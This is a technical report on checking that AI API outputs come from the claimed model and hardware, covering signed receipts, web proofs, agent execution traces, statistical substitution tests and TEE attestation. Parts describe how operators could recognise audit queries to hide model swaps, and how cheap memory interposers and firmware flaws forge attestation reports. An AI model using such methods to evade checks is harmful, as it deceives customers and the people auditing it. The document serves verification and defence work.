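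An operator's signature is weak evidence that the operator is honest, but here the insurer is checking the clinic, which can't forge that signature. For this purpose a receipt is better than a web proof, because it needs no notary and takes almost no extra time. The insurer only has to check that the API's operator signed it, because AEX also lets gateways sign, and a receipt from a gateway that the clinic runs would be no better evidence than the clinic's log.

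Guan is clear about the limits. AEX does not prove that:

- the answer is true;
- the operator used particular weights or hardware;
- the operator added no hidden prompts, searches or policy text;
- the client can see every intermediate version of an answer that somebody later changed;
- a declared change to an answer was correct or reasonable.

The main obstacle is that operators have to adopt it. Zhang and colleagues rejected server-side signing for DECO partly because the server could then decide which data its users may prove to others. An operator may also hesitate to sign evidence that a customer could use against it. Guan has tested AEX only on one computer, with a simulator in place of a model. In those tests, checking a receipt typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the problem.

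### Agents that make many calls

A summary needs only one call, but an AI agent (a program in which a model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out) may call several services before it acts. Some people present their agents as independent decision-makers and let them manage money. Grigor and colleagues cite reports of developers who impersonated their own agents for profit. They also looked at seven platforms for "autonomous" agents and found that on four of them the operator controls what the agent does.

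VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) is a framework for checking that an output came from a particular agent, even when the host whose machine runs the agent's own code is malicious. It assumes that the host can't break standard cryptography, and that the outside services, including the model's API, behave as specified and don't collude with the host.

Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the method for verifying each of them. The agent's ID is the hash of this document, so changing the model or a tool changes the ID. For a model behind an API, the document includes the server's address, the notary's public key and the hashes of two small programs. One program builds the request from the agent's data, and the other extracts the answer from the response. A verifier checks the notarised exchange against both programs, so the host can't write a text itself and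 add an instruction telling the model to repeat it.

The proof for the whole agent consists of the proofs for its parts. Let $\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{core}}$ be the set of attackers that the proof for the model withstands, and $\mathrm{Adv}_t$ the set that the proof for tool $t$ withstands. The composition theorem states that the whole agent's proof withstands

$$\mathrm{Adv}_A = \mathrm{Adv}_{\text{core}} \cap \bigcap_t \mathrm{Adv}_t,$$

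which are only the attackers that every part withstands. The argument is short. If a verifier accepts a false output and the steps fit together, at least one of the component proofs must be a forgery. Each forgery has a negligible chance of success, and so does a limited number of them together.

For example, suppose an agent uses a web proof for its model and a TEE proxy for its prices. A host that can break the TEE can feed the agent false prices, and the model's web proof will still be valid. A host that colludes with the notary can forge the model's decisions even if the TEE is secure.

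Grigor and colleagues match the available methods to the parts of an agent as follows:

| Method | Suitable for | Who or what the verifier trusts | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE proxy | Models and tools behind an API | The chip maker, the TEE and the API's server | About 1× |
| Local TEE | Models and tools on the host's machine | The chip maker and the TEE | 1–1.3× |
| Web proof | Models and tools behind an API | The notary and the API's server | 2–5× |
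| Inference proof or similar | Very small local models and tools | Cryptography | 100–10,000× |
| Re-execution by a committee | Small programs that always give the same result | An honest majority | One run per member |
| Re-execution only after a challenge | Programs that always give the same result | An honest majority and someone who challenges errors | About 1× at best |

The row on inference proofs is out of date, because FlashProve and Sable can prove inference for much larger models with less computation. They are still far slower than a web proof, but a host running a local model can now realistically choose between a TEE and cryptography.

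### How much web proofs slow an agent down

Grigor and colleagues give the overhead of web proofs as typically under 3×. They tested this with requests of 500 bytes and answers of one kilobyte, and let conversations run for up to 32 messages. The times are in seconds per message:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 (1.51×) | 7.30 (3.35×) |
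| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 (1.37×) | 6.61 (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 (1.16×) | 8.86 (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 (1.77×) | 5.94 (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 (1.77×) | 6.03 (6.70×) |

The "under 3×" figure holds for the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models exceed 3×. The delay grows because the client resends the whole conversation with every new message, so the notary has more data to process each time. Summarising older messages would limit the delay.

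The multiples also make the fast models look worse than they are. The web proof added 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to the first message and 4.3 to 5.2 seconds to the 32nd, whichever model was answering. The added time depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model, which is a great advantage over inference proofs. The direct times come from a single message, so they leave out any extra time an ordinary call would need for a long conversation.

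These results depend on preparing connections in advance. An MPC connection has a fixed capacity, which the parties must choose before they start. In the simple version, one connection carries the whole conversation. Setting it up took 9.8 seconds for six messages, the most it could handle. In the improved version, the host prepares a new, larger connection for the next message while the model is still answering the current one. The initial set-up took about 1.5 seconds, and the system handled all 32 messages.

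The clinic probably won't match these times, because its letters are about 40 times as long as the test requests and the test machines had a network connection of five gigabits per second. The public notary in the tests accepted only four kilobytes of outgoing data per session, so a referral letter wouldn't fit. The clinic or the insurer would need a notary with a higher limit.

### A trading agent with proofs

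Grigor and colleagues also built VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency and publishes a proof with each decision. It gets prices from CoinGecko and a measure of market sentiment from the betting site Polymarket. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decides what to trade, and the agent places the order on the exchange CoW Swap.

VeriTrade uses a TEE proxy for both market data sources, since the data is public and the proxy may read it. The call to Claude contains an API key and perhaps a private trading strategy. The researchers tested this call with a TEE proxy and with a web proof, running each 20 times. A decision took 4.2 seconds on average with the proxy and 5.8 with the web proof. They chose the web proof because an agent that trades only occasionally can wait another 1.6 seconds.

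Anyone can check that a published trade followed from Claude's answer and the recorded market data. But the owner could still publish only the decisions it likes, or hold one back until prices have moved. VET also has no protection against replay, so the owner could present an old proof as a new one. Grigor and colleagues suggest preventing this with trusted timestamps or public random numbers. Replay is less of a risk for an insurer if the proof reveals the letter, because an old summary of another letter would not help the clinic.

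### A valid proof of the wrong model's answer

A web proof shows that a particular server sent an output, but unlike an inference proof, it doesn't show that a particular model computed it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather website. A web proof can show that a report of rain in New York came from that site, but not that it is raining.

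In the same way, if the API's operator swaps Gemma 4 31B for a smaller model, the web proof is still valid. The response may well include the name "Gemma 4 31B", but the operator's software writes that name. TEE proxies and signed receipts have the same limit, and VET assumes that no such swap happens.

A call through an aggregator is even harder to trace. The clinic's connection ends at the aggregator's server, so the web proof identifies the aggregator, not the company that ran the model. *TrustedARI* (2026) also argues that existing web proofs don't suit aggregators, because an aggregator needs some information about each request to build it, route it and charge for it.

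A web proof may still be enough for the clinic. If the full exchange shows that the letter mentioned the heart operation and the server's summary didn't, the clinic has shown that its staff didn't delete the sentence. The insurer also has good evidence that the operator labelled the answer "Gemma 4 31B". To find out whether the label was true, the insurer needs an inference proof or a suitable attestation from the operator, or it has to test the service from outside.

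## Testing a remote service from outside

Most API operators offer neither inference proofs nor attestation, so the clinic usually has only their answers as evidence. It can buy some answers and compare them with what the right model would have written. This works today, and the simplest tests can be run without the operator's help or knowledge. They cost from a fraction of a cent to a few dollars per service. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences, and a test of this sort was the only protection against model substitution that a customer could use alone.

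More precise checks need the operator's help, such as providing a compressed record of the model's internal results or letting the client choose the random seed for sampling. The client can then run a check with just one or two answers, while tests that use only the text need a hundred or more.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies a standard statistical tool, the two-sample test. The tester sends each prompt several times to both the API and a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

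To compare two answers to the same prompt, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which they have the same token. If $k$ is this count, $p$ and $p'$ are answers from the trusted copy, and $q$ and $q'$ are answers from the API, the distance between the two sets is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[k(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs.

Suppose the trusted copy gives two answers, "no known heart disease" and "no known heart problems", which match in three word positions. The API's two answers, "no previous cardiac surgery" and "no previous cardiac operation", also match in three. Across the two sets, only the word "no" matches. The distance is therefore $3+3-2\times1=4$. If one model had written all four answers, they would match about as often across the sets as within them, and the distance would be close to zero.

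To decide whether a distance is suspiciously large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the endpoint fails the test. An honest endpoint fails about 5% of the time.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a model that has changed. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its text.) The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference few customers would mind.

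### Asking for a random number

Language models are bad at picking random numbers, and different models favour different numbers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

The full test has ten such tasks, including picking a random letter, naming a favourite colour and flipping a coin, each given in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The 40 resulting distributions form the model's fingerprint. Bruckner measures the distance between fingerprints on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common). When Bruckner split each model's answers in half, the median distance was 0.140 between halves from the same model and 0.463 between halves from different models.

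Any cut-off between "same" and "different" will reject some honest claims and accept some false ones. At the cut-off where these two error rates are equal, both were 7.3% for the full test and 10.6% with only eight of the 40 combinations, which take about 120 one-word queries. The whole survey of 165 models cost $34.44.

These error rates would probably be higher in practice. Most of the false claims paired unrelated models, but an operator who wanted to cheat would choose a close relative of the advertised model, and related models tend to have similar fingerprints. When the reference comes from a different provider, the chance that an honest endpoint looks closer to it than a false one also falls, from 97% to 88%.

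Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, ask the service to choose between a few digits, sometimes with stated odds. They send each of 12 prompts 50 times and count the answers. The trusted endpoint reports its exact probabilities, so it needs only one query per prompt. For each prompt, they estimate the divergence

$$D=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $q_i$ is how often the service gives answer $i$ and $p_i$ is the reference probability. If the reference picks two digits equally often and the service picks them 80% and 20% of the time, the divergence is about 0.19. Even an honest service scores slightly above zero by chance, so Wu and colleagues subtract the expected chance score and then average over the prompts. Testing one service this way cost about a third of a cent.

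A service that is usually faithful but occasionally very wrong can still look faithful on average. To catch this, a further test collects 20 texts of 500 tokens from each service and has the trusted endpoint score every token. This takes 10,000 extra calls to the trusted endpoint per service, so the fraction of a cent pays for only the first part of the audit.

### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

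Suppose an operator sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, and a single test query catches a substitution half the time. Each query then has a 5% chance of exposing the operator, and the probability that 60 queries all miss is

$$0.95^{60}\approx4.6\%.$$

This calculation assumes that the operator picks requests at random and that the test never flags an honest answer as substituted. Real tests sometimes do, so they need more queries.

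*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) also uses random numbers and strings, but its test, IRIS, estimates the share of requests the operator diverts to another model. IRIS first measures how often the real model and the likely substitute each give answers that look untypical of the real model. If these rates are 2% and 52%, and 12% of the service's answers look untypical, the estimated share is $(12-2)/(52-2)=20\%$. In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, for pairs of models that were different enough to test. The number of queries it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share diverted, so detecting 3% takes about ten times as many queries as detecting 30%.

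*API-TAIL* needs no special questions. The tester runs the advertised model on its own machine and measures how surprising each of the service's answers is to that model. For an answer with tokens $t=1,\dots,L$, the score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at the token returned, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. $H_t$ is the average surprise for tokens the model would generate at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. An answer from the right model should score near zero and will rarely score above 3.

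Honest operators also change the text, for example by using a different temperature or penalizing repeated words. These changes tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model adds a few very high ones. The tester therefore picks the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall and counts the answers that still score above 3. The limit on that count comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For Gemma 4 31B at ordinary answer lengths, the limit is five answers in 200.

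The results are encouraging for the clinic. When the cheaper Gemma 4 26B wrote 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 ordinary-length answers detected the substitution almost every time. With answers of at most 30 tokens, the audit detected it 89% of the time, while an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never did. No ordinary endpoint failed more than 6.9% of the audits, although the researchers had only documentation and a short check as evidence that those endpoints were honest.

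Detection was much less reliable in other cases. When 25% of the longer answers came from the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's own platform, a test of 200 queries detected the substitution only 7% of the time. Heavy quantisation also usually goes undetected. One Gemma endpoint with 4-bit weights but otherwise normal settings failed only 13.5% of audits with longer answers and about 1% with short ones. An operator that advertised 16-bit weights but served 4-bit ones for every request could therefore easily pass.

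### What audits have found

The table gives the main results from commercial services. The reseller audit covers the "shadow APIs" for models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

| Audit | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies, summer 2024 | 11 differed from Meta's weights |
| Bruckner | 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, July 2026 | 10 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models |
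| Zhang and colleagues (IRIS) | 15 pairs of providers serving the same model | 14 pairs differed |
| Wu and colleagues | Six third-party services for DeepSeek V4 Flash, August 2026 | All six differed from DeepSeek's own API |
| Zhang and colleagues (resellers) | 24 endpoints at three resellers | 11 failed identification and three more deviated substantially |

Differences are common, but most of these results don't show fraud. The IRIS researchers attribute the differences between providers to quantisation and to the software that does the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues' control, DeepSeek's own API, passed, but it was compared with itself. Any other company's server would differ from it in some ways, and only one of the six services stated its precision.

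A large difference also doesn't always mean worse answers. Alibaba's cloud service had the highest average divergence in Wu and colleagues' audit, at 0.57, yet it completed 45 of 89 programming and system tasks, compared with 48 for the official API. DigitalOcean's average was much lower, at 0.125, but it had the most extreme individual runs and completed only 33 tasks. Its success rate fell from 82.6% on the shortest tasks to 13.6% on the longest. Occasional bad runs could explain the drop, since they have more chances to disrupt a long task, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so slow service is at least as plausible an explanation.

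The best evidence of outright substitution comes from the resellers. According to the IRIS paper, one endpoint in that audit, sold as GPT-5, had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports the identification but doesn't prove it or establish the seller's intent. They chose popular resellers, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14 they identified. It is also weak evidence about the established companies a clinic would normally buy from.

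### Fingerprints of the model's internal results

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) relies on a little extra data from the operator. As the model writes, the operator records the 128 largest numbers in its last internal layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the same numbers. This is several times faster than generating the answer, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

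Even machines that run the model correctly round differently, so their numbers never match exactly. Rounding mostly affects small numbers, which is why TOPLOC uses the largest. A computer stores each number in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent for its rough size and a mantissa for its digits. The verifier accepts a result if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and, where the exponents match, the average difference between mantissas is small.

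Across different graphics chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed in honest runs. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. However, the gap between 16-bit and 8-bit computation was small in early tests, so the method may not reliably catch a service that saves computation by using 8-bit.

TOPLOC also can't show that the large model generated the text. An operator could generate a summary with a small model, then run the large model over the finished text, and the summary would pass TOPLOC but not a full inference proof. The operator would still save money, because that single pass costs much less than generating the text with the large model.

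### Repeating the run with the same seed

*DiFR* avoids this problem by checking the output tokens. The software that samples tokens generates its random numbers from a seed. If the client and the operator agree on the seed, the verifier can work out which token should have come next.

In a common method of sampling, the model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, the software adds random noise $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$, and the token with the highest total wins:

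$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i).$$

Suppose the temperature is 1, "heart" scores 5.0 and "cardiac" scores 4.8, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the next token should be "cardiac". If the operator returned "heart", the verifier records a gap of 0.3. Rounding shifts the totals only slightly, so an honest operator's token usually differs from the expected one only when two tokens are almost tied, and the gap is then tiny. A different model produces larger gaps more often.

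The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on several types of hardware. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method separated 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of two of the clinic's summaries. Smaller changes, such as storing intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

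Testers still have to judge which runs to count as honest. For one Qwen model, a second widely used program for running models produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit change. *DiFR* leaves that program out of its main baseline because including it would have meant tolerating the 8-bit change as well.

The operator has to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method. Open-source serving software already supports this, so it requires much less of the operator than a TEE. It could also help with the clinic's dispute. A web proof would show the insurer which letter and seed the clinic sent and which summary came back, and the insurer could then check the summary against Google's public weights. One summary may be too short to reveal quantisation, but it should usually be enough to reveal a different model. As with Sable's proofs, this works only if the clinic couldn't choose the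 seed to its own advantage.

### When the operator recognises the test

All the detection rates for text-only tests assume that the operator treats test queries like any others. Wu and colleagues describe an operator who doesn't:

$$Q(x)=\begin{cases}P(x) & \text{if } h(x)=1,\\ R(x) & \text{if } h(x)=0.\end{cases}$$

$P$ is the advertised model, $R$ is the substitute, and $h(x)$ is 1 if the operator thinks that prompt $x$ is a test. In the earlier example, 60 queries had only a 4.6% chance of missing a 10% substitution. If the operator recognises a share $r$ of the test queries and always answers those with the real model, that chance becomes

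$$\bigl(1-0.05(1-r)\bigr)^{60}.$$

The chance that the test misses the diversion rises to 22% if the operator recognises half the test queries and to 74% if it recognises nine in ten. At nine in ten, the clinic would need more than 600 queries to bring the chance back down to 4.6%. If the operator recognises them all, the test will come back clean however many queries the clinic sends, even though the service still diverts 10% of the clinic's letters.

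An operator may be able to recognize a test easily. A customer that normally sends referral letters and suddenly asks for a random number 120 times is easy to spot. Bruckner argues that a tester can reword such questions endlessly, but hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprints survive rewording. New wording also doesn't hide the type of question. The temperature setting can also reveal a test. The *DiFR* check needs no shared seed at temperature zero, so a client can use it on many services now, but an operator could serve the right model at temperature zero and a different one at other temperatures.

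The best remedy is to test real work. *API-TAIL* needs only one answer to each ordinary prompt, so the clinic could score 200 summaries it had already received, and the operator would have no separate test to recognise. But the clinic would need a machine that can run Gemma 4 31B, since sending the letters to an outside tester would expose them to another company. A clinic with such a machine could use it to write the summaries instead, so this kind of test makes more sense for a customer with far more requests than its own hardware can handle.

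### What the tests need for comparison

All these tests need a trusted reference to compare the service with. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy of the published weights. The tests by Bruckner and by Wu and colleagues can instead use an endpoint that the tester trusts, usually the publisher's own API. Such an endpoint also works as the reference for a closed model bought from a reseller, as in the audit of shadow APIs.

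If the clinic buys a closed model directly from its publisher, it has no independent reference. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it can only compare today's answers with earlier ones from the same API. A difference shows that something changed, but the cause could be an announced update, a repair or a cheaper model. The comparison can't reveal a cheaper model if the publisher has served it from the first day, and it can't show whether the bill is correct.

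These tests provide no evidence of who read the prompt, because copying a letter doesn't change the answers. The clinic could plant an invented detail in a letter and watch for it elsewhere, but never finding it wouldn't show that the operator had deleted the letter.

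## Whether attestation holds against the owner of the machine

Unlike tests from outside, attestation can give evidence of who could read a letter, but only if the hardware resists attacks by its owner. Chip makers designed the hardware to resist an owner who controls all the software on the machine, but not one who opens the case. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly shown that such an owner needs little equipment to defeat it.

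### Trusted Computing and its critics

Attestation grew out of Trusted Computing, a project that Intel, IBM, Microsoft and others began around 2000. They wanted PCs to contain a security chip that would record which software had started and sign a report of it for outsiders. A film company could then refuse to send a film to a computer whose player allowed copying, and the computer's owner couldn't make the chip sign a false report.

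Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called this feature "treacherous computing" because outside companies could use the machine against the person who had paid for it. In 2003 another critic, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed an "owner override" that would let owners have the chip sign whatever report they chose. The override would have protected owners from companies that wanted to dictate their software, but it would also have made the reports worthless to anyone with reason to distrust the owner, such as the clinic's insurer.

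The recent physical attacks amount to an owner override that the manufacturers never meant to provide.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, a customer has to trust AMD and has to trust whoever physically hosts the hardware not to attack it. The customer doesn't have to trust whoever runs the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines. In a cloud, the same company usually hosts the hardware and runs the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust its technicians but not its administrators.

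Intel (2026) describes similar limits in a technical paper. Against software attacks, TDX's memory protection covers confidentiality, integrity and replay (putting old data back in place of new). Against physical attacks, it protects confidentiality only partially and does not protect against replay. It does not protect integrity against physical attacks in its default mode, but an optional, stronger mode does so partially.

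The confidentiality is partial because the encryption is deterministic. If the processor writes data $d$ to address $a$ under key $K$, the memory receives

$$c=E_K(a,d),$$

and the same data at the same address always gives the same $c$. Suppose a program stores "yes" or "no" at one address. Someone watching the wires can't decrypt either value, but can see which of two patterns appears. After learning once which pattern means "yes", that person can read every later answer.

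Intel's earlier SGX for PCs varied the encryption with every write. It also supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server design supports up to a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues. Even a 4-bit copy of Gemma 4 31B is far too large for the PC design's encrypted memory.

### Five attacks with cheap equipment

Four of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. BadRAM instead makes a memory module misreport its size. In every case, the attacker also controls the machine's software, as an owner would.

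| Attack | Protection it broke | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | $50 | On SGX, the ability to read and change protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | A machine's attestation key |
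| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, forged reports, and signing keys from a program on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory and a forged measurement |

Intel and AMD responded to the BadRAM attack with software fixes, but KU Leuven, the university behind much of this research, says Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed. SC Media reports that the WireTap researchers extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes from a machine that Intel still rated as fully trusted.

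Chuang and colleagues built equipment to watch a memory bus for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. They used theirs on DDR5, the memory in current servers, so defenders of TEEs can no longer argue that these attacks work only on older DDR4 memory or need a laboratory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.

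TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, without compromising a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from one computer as another's, and forged Intel reports so that the rest of the evidence looked valid. They then ran a chat interface for a language model that passed NVIDIA's attestation even though no TEE protected it. A client who wants evidence about the GPU therefore also depends on the security of the CPU in the same machine.

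Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. In the clinic's dispute, the insurer would rely on a TEE's signature on each summary. If the clinic can extract the signing key, it can sign any summary it likes without changing the attestation report that the AMD chip produced.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Intel TDX in which an interposer makes chosen writes to memory disappear, so the processor goes on using old data that still decrypts correctly. The attack doesn't need to read encrypted data. The researchers used it to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in plain text and restore the original data, so the victim saw no sign of it. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and the attack succeeded only in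 TDX's default mode.

They also started their own virtual machine, which contained a back door, and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. This also worked in the stronger mode. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier attacks had only read data from such a system.

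### How Intel and AMD replied

Intel (2025) answered WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 paper that had already excluded such attacks. It declined to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw, and kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks fall outside SEV-SNP's scope. AMD gives the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for not mitigating another physical attack.

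AMD released updates from December 2025 against the physical attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although that attack was also out of scope. Deterministic encryption is harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine of existing processors with an update. Intel reasonably recommended its stronger mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop has since forged a measurement in that mode.

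The chip makers published these limits, but many services sell TEEs as protection from the operator, who has physical access to the servers. Schemes built on the chips have the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of generative models, puts both memory interposers and swapped GPUs out of scope. A clinic could use such a scheme correctly, and the insurer would still have no protection if the clinic opened its own server.

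In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is mildly reassuring, though a successful forgery would leave little evidence.

### One key, fifty machines

A client checks the machine only through a report whose signature traces back to the chip maker, in this case Intel. Intel certifies a key for each chip, that key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted a chip's key, which let them certify their own attestation keys and sign any report on any computer, including one with no TEE.

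Suppose a small hosting business owns one genuine server, extracts its key and copies the key to 50 ordinary computers. When a client connects to one of them, a short program takes the measurement of the approved software from the public list, adds the client's nonce and its own public key, and signs the report with the copied key. Every signature is valid, so the 50 ordinary computers appear to be protected machines. The nonce doesn't help, because the program can sign a new report whenever a client asks.

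All 50 reports carry the same chip identifier, which is part of Intel's certificate. A client who sees only one connection can't notice anything odd, but clients who compared identifiers could notice that one processor was apparently doing the work of 50 processors.

A stolen key also lets its holder backdate reports. If the clinic extracts its server's key in June, it can sign a report for a summary supposedly written in January. The insurer could limit this by asking the clinic to send a hash of each report on the day the server makes it. A hash received in January would show that the report existed by then, but the clinic could still have forged the report if it already had the key.

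### Attacks that leave the case closed

Guards and locked racks help only against attacks that require physical access to the hardware. Two attacks published in 2026 broke SEV-SNP with software alone. Both misdirect traffic on the Infinity Fabric, which carries data between parts of an AMD processor. Tom's Hardware reports that the first, Fabricked, worked every time and needed no code inside the victim's virtual machine. The second, described in *Mior* (2026), redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so the security processor passes its start-up checks while important protections stay off. A malicious hypervisor could then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

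AMD does promise protection against software attacks, so these results damage its claims more than an interposer does. The flaws may also be easier to repair. Attestation keys change when the processor's firmware does, so once AMD has fixed a flaw in firmware, clients can reject reports from older versions. Until then, an administrator at a large cloud company could carry out such an attack without physical access to the machine.

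### Three owners, three weights

If the clinic has to convince the insurer with a report from its own server, it has the machine, all the time it needs and a motive to forge the report. For a disputed claim of $20,000, $159 in parts is no obstacle. Using the parts takes skill, which is a bigger obstacle, but De Meulemeester and colleagues have released the board designs and firmware, and the clinic could hire someone. A signed report from this server is still better evidence than a text log, which anyone can easily edit, but it isn't good enough to decide a claim if the insurer has a serious reason to suspect fraud. An inference proof would be good enough, because opening the server doesn't help anyone forge one.

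A technician at a large data centre, by contrast, would have to get past access controls and cameras to install an interposer. Using it also requires control of the server's software, which is often another team's job. The technician would gain little from one referral letter and would face serious consequences if caught. De Meulemeester and colleagues say three routes remain realistic: dishonest insiders, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by a government. DDRop also requires only one brief visit, after which the attacker can do the rest remotely.

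The guards are less useful against the company itself, since they work for it. A company that wanted to fake protection across its data centres could start with one extracted key and a handful of people. But it would have to extract many more keys or risk someone noticing the repeated identifiers, and it could lose its whole cloud business if caught. For the clinic's letters, an attestation report from a company with that much to lose is fairly strong evidence.

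Marketplaces for computing power also include small hosts, who may keep one server in an office or a garage, where nobody guards it from its owner. The owner could collect prompts in bulk, even with no interest in a particular patient, or charge protected-hardware prices for ordinary machines. Chuang and colleagues found that blockchain projects often let any machine join from anywhere if it presents a trusted report. A host who joins under a false name has no reputation to lose, so their report deserves hardly more weight than one from the clinic.

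All three could send the same report with the same valid signature. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation gives no evidence that the machine is in a place that prevents physical attacks.

### Revoking stolen keys

If a chip maker learns that someone has extracted a key, it can add the key's certificate to a revocation list, and clients that check the list will reject reports signed with that key. Revocation would stop the host with 50 imaginary machines in one step.

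But somebody has to discover the theft, which the thief has every reason to hide. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) adds that reporting a compromised machine to the chip maker and waiting for the list to change takes time. Clients also have to check the list, which sol pbc's app, for example, doesn't do. And revoking one key leaves the same weakness in every other processor of that generation. A chip maker could revoke the whole generation, but that would also shut down the honest data centres that use it.

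### Evidence of where a machine stands

Intel advises customers to find out how well the platforms they rely on are physically protected. Under its Platform Ownership Endorsements, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify in a draft standard, the owner signs a statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to it. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm designs:

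1. The data-centre company reads each server's chip identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. It issues a certificate saying that this chip is one of its own.
3. The client checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the identifier in it matches the company's certificate.

The check adds about five milliseconds on Intel machines. It also rejects a key extracted from a server elsewhere, such as one in the host's garage, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, which no data-centre company has certified. The company can also withdraw a certificate itself, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

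Other schemes require more evidence. Rezabek and colleagues link the report to a separate security chip that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for this approach and notes that such chips have also had flaws. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members may visit a machine, and additions to the register need a majority vote. A visit provides the best evidence of these because it doesn't rely only on the owner's word, but it is expensive and shows only where the machine was on that day.

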